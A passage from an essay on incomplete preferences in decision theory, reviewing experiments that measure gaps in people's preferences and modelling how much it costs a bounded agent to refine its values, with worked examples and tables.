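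Karni and Vierø also measure gaps that come from uncertain beliefs. The agent compares a bet on an event, such as rain tomorrow, with a lottery that offers the same prizes at a known chance. If it prefers the bet when that chance is below 30 per cent and the lottery when it is above 45 per cent, its belief incompleteness is 15 percentage points. They prove that this figure equals the width of the range of probabilities the agent entertains for the event, whatever the prizes are. The result holds for agents that prefer an option only when all their probabilities and utility functions favour it. For their measure of overall incompleteness, the agent compares the bet with sure sums, so the measure combines doubts about the weather with doubts about risk.

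The two sources of incompleteness respond differently to the size of the stakes. For a lottery with small stakes, the gap that comes from tastes is approximately

½ (*A*ₘₐₓ − *A*ₘᵢₙ) σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the lottery, and *A*ₘₐₓ and *A*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest degrees of risk aversion among the agent's utility functions. Doubling the distance between the prizes quadruples the variance, and so quadruples this gap. A gap that comes from beliefs only doubles, because it is roughly the range of probabilities times the distance between the prizes. As the stakes shrink, doubts about risk stop mattering and nearly all of the remaining gap comes from beliefs.

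Karni and Vierø call one agent more incomplete than another at a lottery if its gap, the range of sums it can't rank against the lottery, contains the other's. Some agents can't be compared this way. If one has a gap from $4 to $8 and another has a gap from $7 to $12, neither gap contains the other, although we can still compare their widths. Karni and Vierø show that when two investors can be compared, the more incomplete one keeps the same holdings through larger price changes and is harder to predict when it does trade.

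Measuring gaps is much harder if we see only how many people chose each option. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option a range of utilities and compare the ranges as in Fishburn's interval orders. If 60 per cent of people choose the egg over the album, the share who prefer it could be anything from zero to 60 per cent, because any of those who chose the egg may have had a gap between the two.

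Beresteanu and Rigotti solve this by looking for something that changes people's choices without changing their preferences, such as the order of candidates on the ballot, which varies between precincts in Ohio. If a candidate gets more votes where their name comes first, some voters presumably had no preference between the candidates. In two 2018 races for the state's Supreme Court, the order made a small but noticeable difference to Beresteanu and Rigotti's estimates. However, voters who were exactly indifferent could respond to the order in the same way, so the method depends on exact ties being too rare to matter.

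### How wide people's gaps are

The most direct way to measure a gap in people's preferences is to ask them about it. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) had 79 people compare lotteries with a list of sure sums that rose in steps of 50p. For each sum, people marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Across the 33 lotteries, an average of 87 per cent of people marked a "not sure" range. These ranges were typically about 15 per cent of the distance between the best and worst prizes when one result was nearly certain, and about 25 per cent when the result was least certain.

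Five of the lotteries had the same expected value and the same 40 per cent chance of the higher prize, but the gap between the prizes grew sixfold, from £4 (£18 and £14) to £24 (£30 and £6). The average "not sure" range grew about as much, from £1.00 to £6.55. If people had doubts only about their attitude to risk, Karni and Vierø's approximation would predict a range 36 times as wide. The approximation is reliable only for small stakes, so this is a rough test. Still, the ranges grew much as they would if people were unsure how much weight to give a known 40 per cent chance.

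The result also suggests that human precision is relative to the range of values people face. They seem to divide that range into a few rough parts, rather than having a fixed margin of a pound or two within which they can't discriminate. This helps with very large stakes, which a fixed scale would not extend far enough to cover, but it means that the gap in pounds widens as the stakes rise.

Cubitt and colleagues paid people according to their choices, but not for reporting their doubts accurately. Someone who guessed the purpose of the experiment might have reported doubts they didn't have. The evidence is mostly against this. When people valued some of the lotteries a second time, the average width of the ranges changed by only about 0.5 per cent. People's valuations also changed most between the two attempts for the lotteries with wider ranges. But the stability of the ranges doesn't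 show that these gaps would remain if people had better information, because repeating the question gave them no new information about the lotteries.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva tied what students received to their answers. The students compared a coin toss for $20 or nothing with various sure sums. For each sum, they could take either option or choose the chance of getting each, in steps of 10 per cent. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to mix the options, except at the one sum where they are indifferent. Yet 72 per cent of the 148 students included in the analysis mixed them over a range of sums, on average from $5.30 to $11.90. If we count only mixtures that gave each option at least a 40 per cent chance, the average range was $2.70 wide. Only 21 per cent of the students did not mix over a range in any of three such questions.

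The students may have had complete preferences over these ranges and still liked a mixture better than either of its parts, as some theories allow. If so, they forwent nothing by mixing. Agranov and Ortoleva discuss both this explanation and incomplete preferences, and point out that students with no real wish to mix would have given up a non-trivial amount of money by mixing over such wide ranges. When the students had to choose one option or the other, most of those with a range switched from the lottery to the money at a sum inside it, as we would expect if the range marks the sums they found hard to rank against the lottery.

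The share of people who show gaps in their preferences depends a good deal on how an experiment lets them answer. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti paid people according to preferences estimated from their choices, and 39 per cent said they couldn't rank some gambles. The share was about the same when people knew the probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes, which could include doubts about how to weigh a known chance.

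Two other experiments avoided lotteries or forced choices. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could show a tie by selecting several options from a menu. Stable preferences that allowed for ties, gaps or both explained the behaviour of nearly 60 per cent of them well. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some people could put off choosing. Most of those who did so departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by making contradictory choices. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most of them better than complete preferences did.

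Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with a life of perfect health and social relations on a lower income. Each answer halved the range of incomes that might make the two lives equally good, so it worked like an extra bit of precision. The questions stopped after at most ten rounds, or when the person answered "Don't know", as 26 per cent did. The median final range was only €2 a month, but the widest ranges were over €2,300, in a sample whose average monthly income was about €1,800.

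Both figures should be treated with caution. Few people can know to within €2 a month what perfect health is worth to them, so many of those who kept answering were probably guessing towards the end. The widest ranges probably overstate the gaps. If someone earning €1,800 answers "Don't know" when offered €900, their recorded range is zero to €1,800, although they might have firmly rejected €200 if asked. Burone and Decancq distinguish the gaps people report from the imprecision that remains only because the questions stopped.

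Their study also found a problem that the loss formula leaves out. To help the worst-off tenth of people, a government has to rank everyone, so it must choose which point in each person's range to use. Fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower ends of their ranges are still in it when ranked by the upper ends. About two-thirds of those in the bottom tenth by the lower ends had answered "Don't know". Many of them counted as badly off because their ranges were wide, even though their incomes were not especially low.

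### From gap width to forgone value

Economists have a standard index of how much people lose through inconsistent choices, but it doesn't measure gaps in their preferences. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) calculated it for 154 people who each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between three assets. The index is how far we would have to shrink the budgets before a person's choices stopped contradicting each other. The median was 3.6 per cent when people didn't know all the probabilities, and 3.2 per cent in a similar experiment in which they did. These figures are a limit on what a person lost, not an average loss per decision.

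A person with a gap between the egg and the album who always picks the egg gets a perfect score on this index, while someone with complete preferences who occasionally slips does not. Dembo and colleagues interpret direct reversals, in which a person picks one bundle over another and later does the opposite, as signs of incompleteness. Of the 154 people, 134 made at least one such reversal. But a reversal can also come from a slip or a change of mind, so we can't tell from the index how much of the loss was due to gaps.

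We can instead roughly estimate the loss from the widths of the gaps. Suppose a lottery's true value to the person lies in the middle of a gap of width *w*, and the sure sum is equally likely to be anywhere between the lowest and highest prizes, which are *R* apart. The sum falls in the gap with probability *w*/*R*, and is then *w*/4 from the true value on average. If the person tosses a coin in the gap, they lose half of that distance, so the average loss per choice is *w*²/(8*R*).

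| Lottery prizes | Average gap width | Share of distance between prizes | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18 or £14 (Cubitt and colleagues) | £1.00 | 25% | 3p |
| £30 or £6 (Cubitt and colleagues) | £6.55 | 27% | 22p |
| $20 or nothing (Agranov and Ortoleva) | $6.60 | 33% | 27 cents |
| $20 or nothing, near-even mixtures only (Agranov and Ortoleva) | $2.70 | 14% | 5 cents |

These losses are small, as the commenter expected, but they are for people with gaps of average width. The loss grows with the square of the width, so people with unusually wide gaps lose a good deal more. The loss also depends on who chooses the sums. Someone who always offered the students a sum at the edge of their $6.60 gap would cost them $1.65 a choice.

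Much of the loss comes from tossing the coin. Suppose a student instead picks one sum from the $6.60 gap at random as a switching point, and from then on takes the lottery against anything lower and the money against anything higher. The student then goes wrong only for sums between the switching point and the true value, and loses about 9 cents a choice on average, compared with 27 cents when tossing the coin. This completes the student's preferences and avoids two-thirds of the loss, even though the student has learned nothing about the lottery.

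The estimate is less reassuring for careers. Suppose one career really is better for the person whose gap between accounting and music is $30,000 wide. If the salary on offer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, and the true value is in the middle, choosing by coin toss costs them $3,750 a year on average. The loss formula contains a square because it includes the small chance that an agent meets two options it can't rank. Someone already torn between two careers has met such a pair, so their expected loss is proportional to the width of the gap.

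## What does a finer scale cost, and when should refinement stop?

Whether a bounded agent should accept its losses depends on the resources it would need to reduce them. The commenter's last claim was that the loss is usually small relative to the resources needed to represent and compute finer preferences. These two requirements grow differently as the scale gets finer. It is easy to write down a value for a career to the nearest cent, but few people would know the right figure. Two simple models with invented resource figures illustrate the difference.

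### Storing a value

Suppose an agent will make *N* choices, each between two random options worth anything up to *V* dollars. It knows every value exactly but has only *b* bits to store it in. From the earlier formula for random pairs, its total loss is *NV*/6 × 4⁻ᵇ. If each bit costs *c* dollars, the agent's total cost is

*T*(*b*) = (*NV*/6) × 4⁻ᵇ + *cb*.

With 1,000 choices, options worth up to $10,000 and a price of $10 a bit:

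| Bits | Loss over 1,000 choices | Price of the bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $101.73 | $70 | $172 |
| 8 | $25.43 | $80 | $105 |
| 9 | $6.36 | $90 | $96 |
| 10 | $1.59 | $100 | $102 |

The agent should stop at nine bits. A tenth would cost $10 and save less than $5.

If *b* could vary continuously, increasing it would reduce the loss at a rate of ln 4 times the current loss. The agent should stop when this rate equals the price of a bit, which leaves a loss of *c*/ln 4, or about 0.72 times the price of one bit. This remaining loss doesn't depend on *N* or *V*. If the options were worth up to $10 million, the agent would buy 14 bits instead of nine and lose $6.21 over the 1,000 choices, about the same as before.

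So the commenter is right about an agent of this kind, as long as it already has the right number of bits. But under that condition the commenter is right by definition, because an agent has the right number of bits when the benefit of adding another wouldn't justify the resources it would use.

Storage is also far too cheap to explain the gaps people have, which can be several dollars or even $30,000 wide. Even at a millionth of a cent per bit, the agent in the table would stop refining at 24 bits, the precision of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, and its cells would then be less than a tenth of a cent wide.

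### Finding a value out

Now the agent has unlimited memory but must estimate the values. It estimates each option's value *m* times and chooses the option with the higher average. Each estimate has a random error with standard deviation *s*, measured as a fraction of the range of values.

The error in each average has variance *s*²/*m*, so the error *E* in the estimated difference between the options has variance 2*s*²/*m*. If the true difference is *d*, the agent picks the worse option when the error exceeds *d* in the wrong direction, and it then loses *d*. For two random values between 0 and 1, small differences in either direction have a probability density of about 1, so the average loss is about

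2 ∫ *d* × P(*E* > *d*) d*d*, taken from 0 upwards.

This equals half the variance of *E*, which is *s*²/*m*. The approximation works well when the errors are small compared with the range.

Suppose the range is $10,000 and *s* is 0.1, so a single look is typically off by about $1,000. The loss per choice is then about $100/*m*. If each look costs $2, looking *m* times at each of the two options costs $4*m*.

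| Looks at each option | Loss per choice | Price of the looks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $8 | $58 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 10 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 20 | $5 | $80 | $85 |

The best number of looks is five, and the agent then loses as much as it spends. The total is smallest when 100/*m*² = 4, and multiplying both sides by *m* gives 100/*m* = 4*m*, so the loss equals the spending. This equality holds for any price and any amount of noise, provided the agent can afford several looks.

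The remaining $20 loss is therefore small compared with the price of removing most of it, but not compared with what the agent has already paid. Halving the loss would cost another $20 and save only $10. The loss also grows with the stakes. If the range and the noise were both 100 times as large, the agent would look 50 times at each option, spend $200 and still lose about $200.

The models differ because each extra bit of storage requires the same resources as the last, whereas halving the error of an estimate requires four times as many observations. At these rates, the agent that has to estimate values does about as well as a perfectly informed agent that has only nine cells, or a little over three bits, so extra memory would be of little use to it.

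The agent can save money by looking more often when the choice is close. After two looks at each option, its estimates will differ by at least $3,000 for about half of all random pairs. In those cases it will very rarely be wrong about which option is better, so it can stop and keep its remaining looks for closer pairs. *Resource rationality* means making the best trade-off between the quality of decisions and the computation they require. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* treats this trade-off as a problem in which a person decides at each step whether to think further or act.

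However, leaving close pairs unranked is expensive. If the agent takes five looks but tosses a coin unless the estimates are at least two standard errors apart, it loses almost $90 a choice instead of $20. Close estimates are unreliable, but they are still better than a coin, and the agent has already paid for them. The price of information can be a good reason to settle for rough estimates, but the agent should still use the ones it has.

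Limited data can also make it sensible to use fewer categories. Someone who remembers 60 restaurant meals could sort them into three types, with 20 meals each, or 30 types, with two meals each. An average of two meals is about three times as noisy as an average of 20. Al-Najjar and Mallesh Pai model decision makers who for this reason avoid fine distinctions they could make. In their model, the coarseness of the categories depends mainly on the amount of data, and a decision maker may choose coarser ones when the stakes rise. In the storage model, higher stakes favor finer categories, because the agent already knows every value.

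### Remembering what has come before

An agent that knows its ranking still needs memory to apply it to a long list. Salant's *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (2011) measures that memory by counting "states", the different conditions an agent can be in as it goes through a list one option at a time. An agent that always picks the best of *n* possible options needs *n* − 1 states, because it has to remember the best option so far. It doesn't need a state for the top-ranked option, because the agent can stop as soon as it finds that option.

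A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. It needs only one state but can still do quite well. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $10,000, and after each one there is a one-in-nine chance that the list ends. The best one-state rule is to take the first option worth more than $7,500, which also yields $7,500 on average. Always picking the best option would yield about $8,160, and picking at random $5,000. So a single state gives the agent almost four-fifths of what it could gain by choosing perfectly instead of at random.

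Salant proves that any rule simpler than picking the best must depend on the order of the options. He also describes the best rule with a given number of states. An agent using this rule fully ranks a few "pivotal" options, compares everything else with a threshold, and raises the threshold whenever it meets a better pivotal option. It tends to favour options near the start of a list, and it may pass over an option in the middle that it would have taken at the end. Salant mentions an internal American Airlines study from 1981 that found travel agents booked the first flight on the screen 53 per cent of the time.

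Order effects are therefore weak evidence of gaps. Beresteanu and Rigotti assumed that people swayed by the order of names on a ballot had no preference between the candidates, but someone with a complete ranking might be swayed too if they were saving memory.

Gaps themselves save very few states. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 options in ten groups of 100 and can rank options within a group but not across groups. If it keeps the first option it meets until it finds one it prefers, it needs 991 states, compared with 999 for a complete ranking. Either way, it must be able to remember nearly any option it might still want to return to.

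Salant leaves out other kinds of effort, such as finding the next option or working out how good it is. But the effort of keeping track does seem to affect people. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports an experiment in which most participants used simpler rules than the task called for. They switched to the best rule when a computer kept track of past events for them.

### Building a ranking from a few questions

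An agent doesn't have to store or compare every option separately. Mandler (2018), in *Coarse, efficient decision-making*, studies an agent that sorts options by several criteria and then combines the results. For example, an agent that sorts films into four genres, three kinds of director and two kinds of cast can distinguish 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 types of film after comparing only ten pairs of categories (six for genre, three for director and one for cast). Comparing every pair of types directly would take 276 judgements, but an agent with transitive preferences could infer many of them. Mandler notes that it would need about *n* log₂ *n* judgements, or roughly 110 here.

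Mandler finds that the most efficient criteria often have just two categories. Five yes-or-no criteria can distinguish up to 32 types, which is enough for the 24. The number of criteria needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of types, much like the number of bits in the storage model. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2008) makes a similar point about checklists, since 20 yes-or-no questions can separate over a million classes of option.

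The result depends on the cost of finding a new criterion. In the cost function that Mandler suggests as reasonable, two yes-or-no criteria cost less than one three-way criterion only if finding a new criterion costs less than comparing one pair of categories. That seems unlikely in many decisions, since it's usually harder to think of a new way to judge a career than to say whether high pay is better than medium pay. Mandler also proves a result that holds even when discovery costs are large and criteria differ in value. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, there is a limit to how many categories any one criterion should have, however many distinctions the agent wants to make.

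Yes-or-no criteria also tend to produce complete preferences. If three criteria have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each option gets a score from 0 to 7, so any two options either tie or one scores higher. Criteria with three or more categories can produce a cycle when the agent combines them by majority vote, as happened with the company board, but yes-or-no criteria can't. So for Mandler's agent, economising on effort leads to a complete ranking, with ties but no gaps.

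However, this agent must have definite weights. Someone who can't say whether love should count for 0.4 or 0.6 against money will still have gaps in their preferences, no matter how little effort it takes to sort careers by each. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler gives the example of someone who is sure that a tiny rise in salary doesn't make up for a long commute but can't say how large a rise would.

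### Where to put a limited number of cells

The agent can also reduce its losses without more precision, by moving the boundaries between its cells. The economist Arthur Robson suggested in 2001 that if an animal can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value, natural selection should put the boundaries between them where they help the animal most. He assumed that selection minimises the chance of a wrong choice. When the choice is between two random options, an option is then equally likely to fall in any cell, so cells are narrower where options are more common.

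Nick Netzer replied in 2009 that selection should depend on the size of mistakes as well as their number. A mistake within a wide cell tends to be larger, so rare options should get more cells than they do under Robson's rule. If *f* is the probability density of options at a given value, the number of cells per dollar there should be proportional to *f* under Robson's rule but to *f*^(2/3) under Netzer's, at least when there are many cells.

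For example, suppose three-quarters of options are worth less than $1,000 and the rest are spread evenly between $1,000 and $10,000. Options are 27 times as dense in the lower range. Under Netzer's rule, the lower range gets 27^(2/3) = 9 times as many cells per dollar. The upper range is nine times as wide, so each range gets half the cells.

| How an agent places 256 cells | Cells below $1,000 | Cells above $1,000 | Chance of a mistake | Average loss per choice |
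|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 26 | 230 | 1.1% | 14 cents |
| Robson's rule | 192 | 64 | 0.20% | 2.5 cents |
| Netzer's rule | 128 | 128 | 0.24% | 1.1 cents |

An agent using Netzer's rule makes more mistakes than one using Robson's but loses less than half as much. With the same number of cells, the agent loses far less under either rule than it would with cells of equal width. To cut the loss from 14 cents to 1.1 cents by adding equal-width cells, it would need about three and a half times as many.

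These rules are for an agent that keeps facing the same mixture of options. If the range of options changed, the agent would need to move its cells. People may do something like this, since the "not sure" ranges that Cubitt and colleagues measured grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the prizes.

### Paying for information by the bit

Another group of theories puts a price directly on the information an agent uses to choose. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that starts with probabilities *Q*(*x*) of choosing each option *x*, out of habit or prior knowledge, and changes them to *P*(*x*) by deliberating. It maximises

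Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/α) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting probabilities, and 1/α is the penalty per unit of change. The best *P*(*x*) is proportional to *Q*(*x*)*e*^(α*U*(*x*)), so the agent usually picks better options but sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose there are two options, the agent starts with an even chance of choosing either, and 1/α is $10. (With natural logarithms, this is the price of about 1.44 bits.)

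| Difference in value | Chance of picking the better option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52% | 48 cents |
| $10 | 73% | $2.69 |
| $30 | 95% | $1.42 |
| $100 | 99.995% | half a cent |

The average loss never exceeds about $2.80, however far apart the options are, because the agent either has little to lose or has good reason to pay for the information. This strongly supports the commenter, but the limit depends on the agent's starting point. If habit gives the better option only a 1 per cent chance and the options differ by $30, the agent picks the better one only 17 per cent of the time and loses about $25 on average.

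Rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to economics in 2003, also penalizes the use of information, but lets the agent decide what to pay attention to. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that such an agent chooses by the same kind of formula, with starting probabilities that match how often it chooses each option overall. These starting probabilities suit the situations the agent expects, whereas habits formed in other situations may not.

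It also matters whether bits are the right unit for measuring an agent's effort. Ortega and colleagues justify using them with an agent that draws options at random until one meets its target. The agent needs eight draws on average to find an option in the best eighth, which they count as 3 bits, and 1,024 draws to find one in the best 1,024th, which they count as 10 bits. The number of bits slightly more than triples, while the number of draws grows 128-fold. Measuring effort in bits may be reasonable if the agent can inspect many options at once, which their search method allows. But if every draw adds to the effort, each extra bit takes twice as much effort as the one before.

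These formulas also treat all distinctions of a given size as equally hard. The agent in the table would find choosing between an egg and the same egg plus a dollar as hard as choosing between the egg and an album worth a dollar more. People find the first choice trivial, so a theory of the gaps in their preferences has to allow some distinctions of the same size to be easier than others.

### Calculating over possible futures

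An agent with precise values for every result still has to work out which results its actions might lead to. Bales points out that calculating expected utility becomes intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible states, and each further feature doubles the number. Multiplying values by probabilities can also add digits, as in Kaneko's theory, but this is a small problem compared with the number of states.

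Some researchers argue that even an agent that only behaves as if it maximised expected utility must have solved the intractable problem. If so, no real agent could satisfy the axioms across a sufficiently detailed set of choices. Bales thinks this conclusion is hasty. An agent can group states together, so that it considers ten features instead of 30 and has only 1,024 states to deal with. It may also be able to approximate the right answer with little computation. Either way, it will miss distinctions that might have mattered.

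Shortcuts can cause large, systematic errors. Liu and Shenoy (1995), in *A Theory of Coarse Utility*, suggest that people judge a complicated lottery by focusing on one prize and the chance of winning at least that much. For example, a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $0, $100 and so on up to $900 offers a 70 per cent chance of at least $300, or a 50 per cent chance of at least $500. A person who multiplies each prize by the chance of winning at least that much, and uses the highest result, values the lottery at 0.5 × $500 = $250. They would choose a sure $300 over the lottery, even though its average prize is $450, and give up $150 on average.

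Liu and Shenoy offer their theory mainly as a description of how people choose, and it uses more complicated values and probability weights than this example. The theory never ranks a lottery above one that gives a higher chance of reaching each prize level, but it violates independence. Someone who used the simple version would have complete preferences and could decide easily, but would consistently undervalue lotteries with many prizes. Adding decimal places wouldn't help, because the error comes from the method.

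### Deciding how precisely to decide

An agent that wants to stop refining at the right point has to work out where that point is, which also takes effort. Ortega and colleagues point out that maximising the value of a plan minus the cost of evaluating it is another maximisation problem, usually harder than the original. Solving this second problem has a cost that the agent left out, and including that cost creates a third problem, and so on.

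They avoid the regress by supposing that the agent doesn't calculate the trade-off. It keeps improving its plan until something interrupts it, then acts on the best plan it has. An outside observer could still describe the result as a compromise between utility and effort. The economist Barton Lipman had taken another approach in 1991. He showed that under certain conditions the regress converges, so a single problem can represent all its levels. This lets us model limited rationality consistently, but it doesn't mean that a limited agent could solve that problem with little effort.

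In practice the regress may do little harm, because a rough answer is often good enough. In the estimation model, the agent's total cost is $40 if it takes five looks at each option and $50 if it takes ten, so avoiding that twofold error is worth at most $10. The agent can also decide one look at a time. A fifth look at each option saves $5 and costs $4, but a sixth saves only $3.33 for the same $4, so the agent should stop at five. For this it needs a rough idea of how noisy its looks are and how widely the options vary, and it can learn both from experience.

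Larger errors are more serious. An agent that looked at each option 50 times would have a total cost of $202. The reply to the regress doesn't guarantee that an agent will be nearly right about when to stop, especially in a situation it hasn't met before.

### When more precision would pay

The commenter's claim is therefore most plausible for an agent that has adjusted its precision to the choices it usually faces. Suppose the storage agent bought nine bits for options worth up to $10,000, then faces options worth up to $10 million. If it stretches its cells to cover the new range, it will lose about $6,360 over 1,000 choices. Five more bits would cost $50, less than 1% of that loss, and would reduce the loss to about $6.

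An opponent who selects the offers can make even familiar stakes expensive. If the opponent always picked options from opposite ends of a cell and the nine-bit agent tossed a coin each time, the agent would lose about $9,770 over 1,000 choices. An agent that expected this would buy 18 bits for $180 and lose about $19. The claim could then hold again, but only once the agent had bought precision with such opponents in mind. If the opponent repeats the same trades, the agent can defend itself much more cheaply by remembering rejected options than by buying a finer scale.

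The claim also fails for some choices that people make only once or twice. For the person whose gap between accounting and music is $30,000 wide, choosing by coin toss costs an average of $3,750 a year if one career really is better. Suppose a few months' trial of each would cost $5,000 and halve the gap around the true value. The average loss would fall to about $940 a year, because the salary on offer would lie outside the gap half the time and mistakes inside it would be half as large on average. The trial would pay for itself in less than two years.

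But if the person's concerns don't determine how much money makes up for less music, then leaving the question open causes no loss that would justify the trial. The person should stop looking when new information no longer changes the range, even if the range is still wide.
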